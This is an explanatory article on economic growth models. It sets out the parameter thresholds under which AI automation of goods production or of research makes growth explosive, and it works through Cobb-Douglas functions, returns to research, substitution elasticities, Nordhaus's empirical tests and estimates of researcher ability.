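# When automation by AI makes economic growth explosive: the threshold conditions in one-sector and multi-sector growth models

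## What explosive growth means in a growth model

In growth theory, explosive growth is growth whose rate rises so quickly that output, or some other quantity in the model, becomes infinite at a finite date. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because ordinary growth models can produce explosive growth once machines do enough of the work that people do now. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Some models of AI turn this steady growth into explosive growth, while others with nearly the same equations produce only a modest acceleration.

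The two outcomes are usually separated by an inequality among a few parameters, called the threshold condition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives one for an economy in which several kinds of research feed one another. Growth in that economy explodes if the feedback among technologies and the feedback from output to investment together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

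### Output, capital and ideas

A growth model starts from a rule for how much an economy makes with what it has. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, the stock of ideas about how to use capital and labour. The exponent α is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital. In a competitive market it is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. If α is one third, giving the same workers twice as much capital raises output by only 26%.

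Doubling capital and labour doubles output, since one could build a second copy of every factory and staff it the same way. The new factories can use the same ideas as the old ones. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of a new solar panel design, which one factory can use without limiting another's use of it. So if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns, and most explosive results depend on it.

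Capital grows through investment. If people save a fixed fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

change in K = s · Y − δ · K

Technology grows through research. The usual law comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

change in A = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The parallel-research exponent λ is the percentage rise in the flow of ideas from 1% more effort at one time. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work: at λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers find ideas only twice as fast. The difficulty parameter β governs how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ / A^β, so with β = 1 every doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that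 a given research staff can deliver.

A rough look at history indicates that β is positive. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) points out that the number of researchers has grown enormously while productivity growth has held roughly constant or slowed. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the extra researchers should have sped up growth.

For technology to grow at a constant rate, E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r: the long-run percentage rise in a technology from 1% more research effort. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological growth dwindles towards zero. A model of this kind is called semi-endogenous, because the ideas come from inside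 it while the growing supply of researchers comes from outside. (Estimates of r vary a good deal with the technology; for the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use 0.32.)

If λ is constant and above zero, however small, the law implies that enough researchers working at once can advance technology at any speed. This seems implausible, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why the law could work well enough until now. Automated research could increase that effort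 far beyond past levels.

### The equation behind the explosion

Models with several growing quantities are awkward to solve, but their behaviour often resembles that of a single quantity x obeying

change in x = g · x^p

Let x start at 1, so that g is the initial growth rate. As x grows, the growth rate is g · x^(p−1), which falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

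Both accumulation rules are examples of this equation. If technology and labour are fixed and wear is ignored, capital follows it with p = α, because each year's investment is proportional to K^α. If research effort is fixed, technology follows it with p = 1 − β. Both values of p are normally below 1, so neither capital alone nor a research staff of constant size can sustain a steady growth rate.

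With p below 1 the solution is

x = [1 + (1−p)·g·t]^(1/(1−p))

and x rises for ever while its growth rate sinks towards zero. With p equal to 1, x = e^(g·t), which is ordinary exponential growth. With p above 1,

x = [1 − (p−1)·g·t]^(−1/(p−1))

Here the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

t = 1/((p−1)·g)

which is the date of the explosion. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, obtain the same date for a technology that improves itself, apart from the choice of units.

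If p = 1.5 and g = 4%, x becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years. The first doubling of x takes 14.6 years, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. With p = 2, a case that Trammell and Korinek work through, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes one year, x becomes infinite after two years.

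The date of the explosion is far more sensitive to p than whether the explosion happens at all. If g stays at 4% and p falls to 1.05, the explosion is still certain in the model but 500 years away.

*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) contains a proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that the threshold is exactly 1, based on how long x takes to reach infinity. At level x, a small step upward takes a time proportional to 1/x^p, and the sum of those times over all levels out to infinity is finite only if p exceeds 1. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold, because it subtracts an amount proportional to x, which is much smaller than x^p once x is large enough. In the one-variable equation, however, x may never start growing if its initial value is too small.

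### Balanced, double-exponential and explosive paths

The growth rate can also grow exponentially, in which case x grows faster than it would at a steady rate but does not reach infinity at a finite date. The table compares these paths for an x that starts at 1 and initially grows by 4% a year. On the double-exponential path, the growth rate rises by 2% of its value each year, so it goes from 4% to 4.08% after one year.

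| Path | x after 25 years | x after 40 years | x after 49 years | Growth rate in year 49 | x after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading (p = 0.5) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2% | 9 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 4% | 55 |
| Double-exponential | 3.7 | 11.6 | 28 | 11% | about 350,000 |
| Explosive (p = 1.5) | 4 | 25 | 2,500 | 200% | none: infinite in year 50 |

For the first quarter-century the last two paths are hard to tell apart.

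Balanced growth is a path on which every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate. The row with p = 1 is the simplest example, but it requires p to equal 1 exactly. Davidson takes seriously the problem that many models generate steady growth endogenously only if some parameter has one precise value, and that the smallest departure from this value sends growth to infinity or to zero. Semi-endogenous models don't need such an exact value. Their p is below 1, which would make growth fade, but they offset this by assuming that the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially.

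Growth is typically double-exponential when capital can reproduce itself without labour, and technology that improves at a constant exogenous rate keeps speeding up that reproduction. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. If the growth rate of x starts at g and itself grows at rate h, then x = exp[(g/h)·(e^(h·t) − 1)], which soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call growth whose rate rises without bound but stays finite at each moment a "Type I" explosion, and growth that reaches infinity in finite time "Type II". From here on, "explosive" refers only to Type II.

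"Explosive growth" is also commonly used to mean growth above a threshold rate. Davidson defines it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu similarly require output 30% above its highest earlier level. An economy that grew at 40% a year forever would meet both definitions without exploding in the mathematical sense. In the table, the growth rate passes 30% in about year 43 on the explosive path and around year 101 on the double-exponential path.

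No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, and Trammell and Korinek's earlier review notes that physics also rules out eternal exponential growth. An economy could still follow an explosive path for a time, until land, energy or something else that the model leaves out limits growth. The model stops applying at that point, which may come late on the path. Erdil and Besiroglu put current human energy use at about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth. Under the crude assumption that output needs energy in fixed proportion, output could therefore grow ten-thousandfold. On the explosive path in the table, x reaches 10,000 only half a year before it becomes infinite, so the energy limit would leave the first 49 years of the forecast unchanged.

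### How easily one input replaces another

Whether output can grow along with a growing input depends on how well that input can replace the inputs that do not grow. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they keep the ratio fixed, as with left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are worthless without right shoes to match.

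Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, with one unit of each to begin with and output of 1, and suppose machines then multiply the first task a hundredfold while the second stays put. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = [½·X1^ρ + ½·X2^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

At σ = 2 output rises to about 30, and it would keep rising without limit if the first task did. The two tasks are gross substitutes whenever σ is above 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, and output rises to 10. Output can still grow without limit, but a millionfold increase in the first task would raise it only a thousandfold. At σ = 0.5 output rises to 1.98, and no further increase in the first task can raise it above 2. When σ is below 1 the tasks are gross complements, and the scarce task limits output.

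After the hundredfold increase, the abundant task accounts for 91% of spending at σ = 2, half at σ = 1 and 1% at σ = 0.5. Food behaves like the last case, because people spent a larger share of their incomes on it when it was much scarcer.

Trammell and Korinek write in the newer review that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no greater than 1. Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of exactly 1, is therefore the assumption most favourable to explosive growth that this evidence allows. It is also convenient, because whether growth explodes can be worked out by adding and multiplying exponents. When tasks are complements, the answer depends on how fast automation advances.

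### Automation and the inputs that grow with output

The economist Joseph Zeira proposed a model in 1998 that connects automation to those exponents. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks. One unit of capital does one unit of any automated task, and one unit of labour does one unit of any other task. If there are ten equally important tasks and machines do three of them, the model reduces, up to a constant, to the production function above with α = 0.3. Automating a fourth task raises α to 0.4.

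Now let AI take over a fraction f of the tasks that labour still does. That fraction of labour's weight passes to capital:

Y = A · K^(α + f(1−α)) · L^((1−f)(1−α))

When α is one third and f is one half, capital's exponent rises from one third to two thirds, and labour's falls from two thirds to one third.

This transfer matters because capital grows when output grows and labour does not. Suppose a new idea raises output by 1%. At a constant saving rate, the capital stock eventually rises by 1% too. With a capital exponent of one third, that capital adds another 0.33% to output, which leads to more capital, which adds 0.11%, and so on until the total increase in output approaches 1.5%. With an exponent of two thirds, the total approaches 3%. With an exponent of 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. The machine must be worth using, but it need not do the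 task better than the worker did, because the effect depends only on the economy being able to make more machines, but not more workers, out of its own output.

An input of the first kind is called accumulable. Capital is accumulable by construction, and technology becomes accumulable if higher output leads to more research. Accumulable technology can create increasing returns, meaning that doubling every accumulable input more than doubles output. The loop can then behave like the one-variable equation with p above 1, provided ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

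Labour used to be accumulable as well. On Davidson's account, for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 the demographic transition broke this feedback loop in the richer countries, as people had fewer children when they grew wealthier. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards and settled near its modern rate. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, since output can buy more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu rest much of their case on the claim that labour is the one input that is both central to production and impossible to expand by reinvestment. They argue that a technology that replaces labour therefore differs in kind from electricity or the car.

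The historical half of the argument has decent support but is not settled. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another and found that their technological rank in 1500 matched their population rank in 10,000 BCE, as the loop implies. David Roodman fitted an explosive curve to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years and found a good fit. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity by 2047. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, the industrial revolution came on faster than Roodman's own model predicts, and most work on very long-run growth emphasises a one-time structural change around then. Davidson, who reviews this evidence, gives the loop an important role but does not treat it as the full explanation.

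Taken literally, Zeira's model also implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but neither changed much in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest one explanation, which Aghion and colleagues discuss. The economy may create new tasks for people about as fast as it automates old ones, so that the automated fraction, f, stays constant. We can still use the model for the narrower question of what would follow if f did rise.

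### Letters that change their meaning

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things, and confusing some of these meanings can reverse a result. A higher φ means that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate in Erdil and Besiroglu, but it means the opposite in Aghion and colleagues, who also use φ for 1 − β in one example and for −β in another. The table gives the meanings used from here on.

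| Letter | Meaning from here on | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technology that raises output from all inputs together | Trammell and Korinek: technology that makes capital alone more productive, with B for labour |
| α | Capital exponent in goods | Erdil and Besiroglu: β in one model; in another, α is labour's exponent |
| β | Difficulty parameter | Aghion and colleagues: the automated share of tasks; Jones: capital's exponent in research |
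| λ | Parallel-research exponent | Usually the same |
| r | Returns to research, λ/β | Often written out as a ratio |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution | Jones: the exponent on technology in goods production; Trammell and Korinek: ε |
| f | Automated share of labour's tasks | Erdil and Besiroglu: the share of investment that goes to AI, and elsewhere the share of tasks that only people can do |

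## Automating the production of goods alone

If machines could do all the work of making goods, including the making of more machines, growth would no longer depend on the supply of workers. Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest version of this case, in which machines and people can do exactly the same jobs:

Y = A·K + B·L

Here A is what one unit of capital produces in a year on its own, and B is what one worker produces. Because output can serve as capital, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year. A and B may rise over time, but at a rate that doesn't depend on how much the economy produces.

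### Machines that build machines

Suppose that people save a quarter of output (s = 0.25) and that 5% of machines wear out each year (δ = 0.05). Once machines greatly outnumber workers, capital grows at the rate s·A − δ. With A = 1, a machine produces its own value in a year, and capital and output both grow by 20% a year. Labour's share of output shrinks towards zero. With A = 1/3, a machine produces only a third of its value in a year and growth is 3.3%, so full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth.

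Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap the machines would have to be. In their version, output is a Cobb-Douglas function of workers and ordinary capital, with an exponent of 0.7 on workers, and firms can buy AI workers as they buy any other equipment. Technology does not improve at all. Growth is then exponential, at a rate proportional to s/c^0.7, where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. It exceeds 30% a year, their looser threshold for explosive growth, if

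c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that value, a saving rate of 20% is enough. At $30,000, the same saving rate would give growth of about 18%. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing costs, although much of today's work also needs a body.

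If A rises, growth speeds up. In the first example, if A starts at 1 and rises by 2% a year, the growth rate climbs from 20% to 45% after 35 years and to 95% after 70. This growth is double-exponential, but it is not explosive in the strict sense. Better machines raise the multiplier g in the one-variable equation but leave capital's exponent p at exactly 1. For a finite-time explosion, A would have to rise in response to the growing capital stock, as it can when machines do research as well as produce goods.

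### How close a substitute a machine must be

Most machines can't do everything a worker does. With an elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour, and a weight a on capital, the production function becomes

Y = [a·(A·K)^ρ + (1−a)·(B·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Whether capital can keep growth going depends on how much output each machine yields once machines are very plentiful. If σ is 1 or less, output per machine falls towards zero, so growth from accumulation alone fades. Above 1, output per machine never falls below A·a^(σ/(σ−1)), because machines can produce something even with no workers at all. Capital can then sustain growth by itself if saving at this minimum still outpaces wear:

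s·A·a^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ

An elasticity slightly above 1 may not be enough for a long time. With a = ½, A = 1 and the earlier saving and wear rates, the left side is 6.25% at σ = 2, just above the 5% wear, but only 0.8% at σ = 1.25. If A keeps improving at a constant rate, any σ that stays above 1 will eventually suffice. In a simulation in Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, σ is 1.25 and the technology embodied in capital improves unusually fast, by 10% a year, yet growth accelerates sharply only after about 70 years. Wages accelerate too, growing by 200% a year by year 80, because output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

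It may be enough for machines to replace people in making capital goods. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines unaided while consumption goods, C, still require workers:

change in K = s·A·K − δ·K

C = [(1−s)·K]^α · L^(1−α)

In these equations, s is the share of capital used to make more capital. If capital grows by 20% a year and α is one third, consumption grows by 6.7% a year, and labour keeps two thirds of the income from making consumption goods. If A rises, growth is again double-exponential. But the result holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making consumption goods is exactly 1. If it is lower, consumption can grow no faster than the technology that makes workers more productive, which is one reason Trammell and Korinek set the case aside.

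An industry approaching this kind of self-replication would pay very little to labour anywhere in its supply chain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators launched in June 2026, includes the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to the owners of capital, traced back through all the suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that the industry could replicate itself without labour. For electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling.

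### What the measured elasticity can tell us

Existing machines do not appear to pass the threshold. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas look reasonable. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, as one would expect if researchers were more likely to publish large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this brought the average down to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use the price of capital as well as wages. This lowered the estimate to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6.

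Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of best method is partly a matter of judgement, but correcting for publication bias is enough to put σ well below 1. Nordhaus, working from earlier reviews and US data, thought the aggregate elasticity was hard to distinguish from 1. He found some evidence that the elasticity between information capital and other inputs is above 1, though perhaps not for computing equipment since 2000.

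All these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to work alongside them. They measure how much firms changed their mix of existing machines and workers when relative prices changed. If AI makes it possible to build a machine that can do a worker's whole job, firms will have an option they didn't have when the data were collected, and the estimated elasticity will no longer describe their choices.

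### When rising wages make robots worth building

Such a machine could exist long before anyone wanted to buy it. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson assumes that investors build machines to replace people only when the wages the machines earn would repay their cost. Trammell and Korinek use this idea in a model where robots never get cheaper but wages keep rising.

Capital in this model can take the form of ordinary equipment, which needs workers, or robots, which replace them. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of equipment and labour, and labour can be human or robotic. A unit of capital can replace θ workers, so a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ. Before there are any robots, another unit of equipment adds α·Y/K to output, while the same capital in the form of robots would add θ·(1−α)·Y/L. Robots become the better investment when

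K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1−α)

With α at one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures of $70 trillion of capital and a labour force of 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. At that level, a robot that could do everything an average worker does, and lasted as long as other capital, would be worth building if it cost less than about $850,000. A robot costing ten times as much would become worth building after about 115 years if capital per worker grew by 2% a year, even if robots did not improve.

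From then on, firms divide new capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. Output becomes a linear function of capital and human labour, as in Y = A·K + B·L, and steady technological progress makes growth double-exponential. Until the switch, an economist who measured σ would get exactly 1, with no sign that it was about to become infinite at the margin. The switch would also happen if the elasticity between equipment and labour were 0.3. A low elasticity today is therefore good evidence that the switch has not happened yet, but weak evidence about when it will. The argument requires that a machine able to do all human work can be built at some finite cost.

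Hanson's own numerical example relies on falling computer prices instead. He gives human labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3% a year at first. When machines take over human work, labour's exponent is added to that of computers and growth rises to 45% a year, so that output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human and keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

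Most of this jump comes from the assumption about computer prices. If they stayed constant, Hanson's formula would put growth at 2.9% before automation and 4.3% after it. Growth remains exponential in either case because Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, in order to keep the estimates conservative. (When he lets technology improve with production experience, even a small fall in labour's exponent can remove the steady path altogether.)

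### Land and other inputs that stay fixed

Exponents that add up to less than 1 have the same effect as an input whose quantity never changes. The obvious candidate is land, including natural resources. Trammell and Korinek add it in Cobb-Douglas form. Writing q for land's share of income and W for the fixed amount of land,

Y = A · F(K, L)^(1−q) · W^q

where A now raises output from all inputs together and F combines capital and labour. After full automation, F grows in proportion to capital. With a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so

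g_Y = g_A + (1−q)·g_Y

and therefore g_Y = g_A/q. Trammell and Korinek put the natural-resource share at no more than 5%. Long-run growth is then 1/(1−0.95) = 20 times the growth of technology. With a capital share of one third and no automation, it is 1.5 times. The formula works for any combination of inputs that cannot grow, including human work that machines can't replace.

| Income share of inputs that stay fixed | Long-run growth ÷ technology growth | Growth if technology improves by 1% a year |
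|---|---|---|
| 67% (all labour, with no automation) | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 33% (half of labour's tasks automated, no land) | 3 | 3% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 5% (land, with all labour automated) | 20 | 20% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 0% | none | Double-exponential |

Even a tiny land share turns double-exponential growth into exponential growth, though Trammell and Korinek regard this as a technicality when the share is small enough. Growth in the first decades may depend more on how productive the machines are. If machines replaced all labour overnight but a dollar of capital still produced only 33 cents of output a year, growth would start at about 4% and reach only about 11% after a century. This assumes the same saving and depreciation rates as before, a land share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year. Growth speeds up only as technology raises the output of each dollar of capital, which it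 does by less than 1% a year. If the machines were far more productive from the start, most of this wait would disappear.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes that capital can substitute moderately well for land. If land and other inputs are gross complements, land's share of income eventually rises towards 100% and output stops growing unless technology makes better use of resources. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, because the resource share is low and not noticeably rising. But they cite estimates that energy and other inputs are strong complements over short periods, which suggests that the share has stayed low because resource-saving technology kept pace with growth. Such technology might not keep pace with an economy growing by 20% a year.

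### Nordhaus's tests

If capital is beginning to drive growth by itself, some signs should appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus proposed six tests for them in a 2021 journal article. He defined a "singularity" as growth above 20% a year. The table gives his results for the United States alongside the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's treatment of the same signs.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Stanford tracker, 2026 |
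|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Omitted as hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Omitted because it could move either way |
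| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | No: no broad surge in industries outside information technology | Omitted for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Extrapolating the trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

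These dates are based on a gradual approach, as in a model where σ is already above 1. In the model with expensive robots, growth, capital's income share and the ratio of capital to output can all stay constant until robots become worth building, so extrapolating them would not predict the change. Nordhaus's fourth test is for a rising ratio of capital to output, but when output is A·K, that ratio is 1/A, which falls as machines improve. Nordhaus expected a rise because he adjusted capital for quality, so that a better machine counted as more capital.

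In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that an unfinished update of Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 left his conclusions intact. The Stanford tracker likewise shows "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Of its twelve indicators, two show strong evidence, three show mild evidence, and seven, including growth in output and productivity, are neutral. Capital's share is one of the two rated strong, but the tracker compares recent values with simulations in which each trend stops in 2010. A share that merely kept rising as it had before the current wave of AI can therefore get that rating.

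## Automating research alone when there is one kind of technology

AI may automate research while people still do much of the work of making goods. A research system produces information, which is cheap to copy and send, whereas a factory needs machines that can handle physical objects. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that scientists and researchers are more exposed to language models than any of ten other occupational groups. They think automating research alone is more likely than automating production alone to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to make growth explode.

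### The loop from technology to output and back

The simplest model has a single kind of technology, A, which makes workers more productive. Labour and capital are gross complements in making goods, so output is limited by labour and roughly proportional (∝) to technology times labour:

Y ∝ A·L

At a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A·L too. If machines do all the research, capital replaces researchers in the law for technology. The growth rate of technology becomes

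g_A ∝ K^λ / A^β ∝ (A·L)^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

With a constant population, this is the one-variable equation with p = 1 + λ − β. When people did the research, p was only 1 − β. Growth is explosive if p is above 1, which means

λ > β, or r > 1

If technology improves by 1%, output also rises by 1%, which is enough to build 1% more research machines. The extra machines raise the growth rate of technology by λ% of its value, but the improvement also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next.

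This derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output, and in an explosion it can't. Aghion and colleagues show that the explosion happens anyway. They take λ to be 1, but their argument works for other values. Choose units so that the constants disappear, and ignore wear. Then technology grows at the rate g_A = K^λ/A^β and capital at the rate g_K = A/K. Multiplying the first rate by the second raised to the power λ removes K:

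g_A · (g_K)^λ = A^(λ−β)

When λ exceeds β, technology eventually grows faster than capital. Replacing g_K by the larger g_A therefore gives

g_A > A^((λ−β)/(1+λ))

The exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises at least as fast as some positive power of technology, which is enough for an explosion. Slow investment delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

### Returns to research in the whole economy

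Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth in US research effort with growth in productivity. To measure effort, they divided spending on intellectual property products, such as software and research, by the wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates the spending could have hired. By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s.

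Their estimate of r for the whole economy is about one third. Research effort rose 23-fold over eight decades, or about 4% a year, so an r of one third corresponds to technology growing by about 1.3% a year. At that r, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep the growth rate from falling. In the model, doubling technology doubles output, which funds only twice as many research machines. Automating research alone would therefore not produce an explosion, or even sustain exponential growth with a constant population.

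The estimate of one third is an average over very different industries, and estimates for computer chips and AI software are above 1. The one-third estimate is also based on research by people, in an economy where the supply of researchers grew mostly by drawing more people into the job.

### Growth below the threshold

If r is below 1, steady growth still requires a growing population, but automation makes each extra person count for more. Let population grow at the rate n. When people do the research and a constant share of them are researchers, technology grows at the rate r·n. When machines do it, research effort grows as fast as capital, at the rate g_A + n, so

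g_A = r·(g_A + n), which gives g_A = n·r/(1−r)

When r is one third, automating research raises long-run growth in output per person from one third to one half of the population growth rate. The gain is much larger when r is close to 1.

| Returns to research, r | Long-run growth with human researchers, if n = 1% | With automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
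| 0.8 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | Double-exponential |
| Above 1 | More than 1% | Explosive |

Output per person has grown by about 2% a year, far faster than the 0.33% or even the 0.5% in the first row. In semi-endogenous models, this is because the share of people doing research has been rising, so research effort has grown much faster than population. That share can't rise forever, so automating research with an r of one third might raise long-run growth above what it would otherwise have been and still leave it well below today's rate.

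Growth could still be fast for decades before it settles down. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, so r is one third, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. If technology was growing by 2% a year, it grows by 20% at first. If population is constant and capital keeps pace with output, each doubling of technology then halves its growth rate. Technology doubles in the first 5 years and quadruples within 15. After 45 years, its growth is back to 2% a year, but it is ten times as advanced as at the start, compared with about two and a half times if it had grown at a steady 2%.

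A hundredfold increase is not an absurd assumption. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, they could support 640 million virtual researchers five years later, although only some of the chips would be doing research. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output, so spending on it could grow substantially before the size of the economy limited it.

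The surge could also have a permanent effect, because faster research would lead sooner to machines that can make goods without workers. The long-run growth rates in the table would then no longer apply, since they assume that only research is automated.

### Whether AI researchers would have higher returns

Estimates of λ based on human research may be too low for AI. A larger budget for human research buys more people, whose separate brains exchange information slowly. A larger budget for AI can also buy a bigger system whose parts are closely connected, so extra effort might lose less to duplication and λ could be higher. It could exceed 1, in which case doubling the effort would more than double the flow of ideas. Trammell and Korinek compare the estimates from human research to an estimate of the benefits of a larger population in a world where everyone had to live on a separate farm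 and no one could form cities or laboratories.

The difficulty parameter β might also be lower, depending on why ideas get harder to find. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, which means that researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything. An AI that can absorb far more of what is known may escape much of this burden. Similarly, if new ideas come from combining old ones, a large model may consider combinations too big for a human mind. Another explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Aghion and colleagues expect that problem to affect an AI as much as a person.

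The share of the difficulty that comes from each cause is unknown. If λ is 1 and r is one third, then β is 3 and machines would have to remove more than two thirds of the difficulty to cross the threshold. With a higher λ, they would have to remove less.

The evidence on researcher quality is better. As the research sector grew, it may have had to hire less able people, so that research effort grew more slowly than spending or headcounts suggest. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. With AI, a firm can run many equally able copies of its best system, so the relevant r is the one for researchers of constant ability.

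They infer this mainly from the expansion of college education. The share of American workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and graduates' earnings became more unequal, as one would expect if many of the new graduates were less able than earlier graduates. People who left research for other jobs had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. This selection among graduates had little effect on the total, though, because the share of graduates who work in research fell.

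The estimate attributes the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates to differences in ability. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, the fall in ability was probably smaller. Two other kinds of evidence also suggest that ability fell. In a 2026 supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which puts the fall at 52.6% by 2021, Ekerdt and Wu compare two generations of young Americans and find that aptitude scores fell among those who became scientists and engineers but not among those who did other work. They also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. But the later inventors might also have been cited less because they had less experience or a heavier burden of knowledge.

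If ability halved over 57 years, it fell by about 1.2% a year. Ekerdt and Wu count 2.6% more researchers each year, so research effort adjusted for ability grew by only about 1.4% a year. In their example, technology grows by 1.5% a year, and the correction raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just over the threshold.

Trammell and Korinek instead give Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of r as about 3/5. Applying the same proportional correction to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of one third gives roughly that value. The uncorrected figures differ at least partly because research effort grew more slowly after 1960 than over the whole period since the 1930s. They are also sensitive to the growth rate of technology. If technology grows at 1% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's method would raise r from about 0.4 to about 0.7. The correction nearly doubles r, but whether that is enough for an explosion depends on the uncorrected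 estimate.

It also assumes that copies are as useful as different people of the same ability. A million copies of one researcher might have similar ideas and duplicate more of one another's work, which would lower λ.

### Information that research cannot produce by itself

Technology may also improve through learning by doing, as people find out what works by making and using things. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the information this produces may be a gross complement to research effort. Even a very large number of excellent AI researchers would then run short of this information unless the economy grew too. Recent progress in AI may be an example. Developers found ways to use the enormous stock of data on the internet, and further advances may need records of what people learn on the job.

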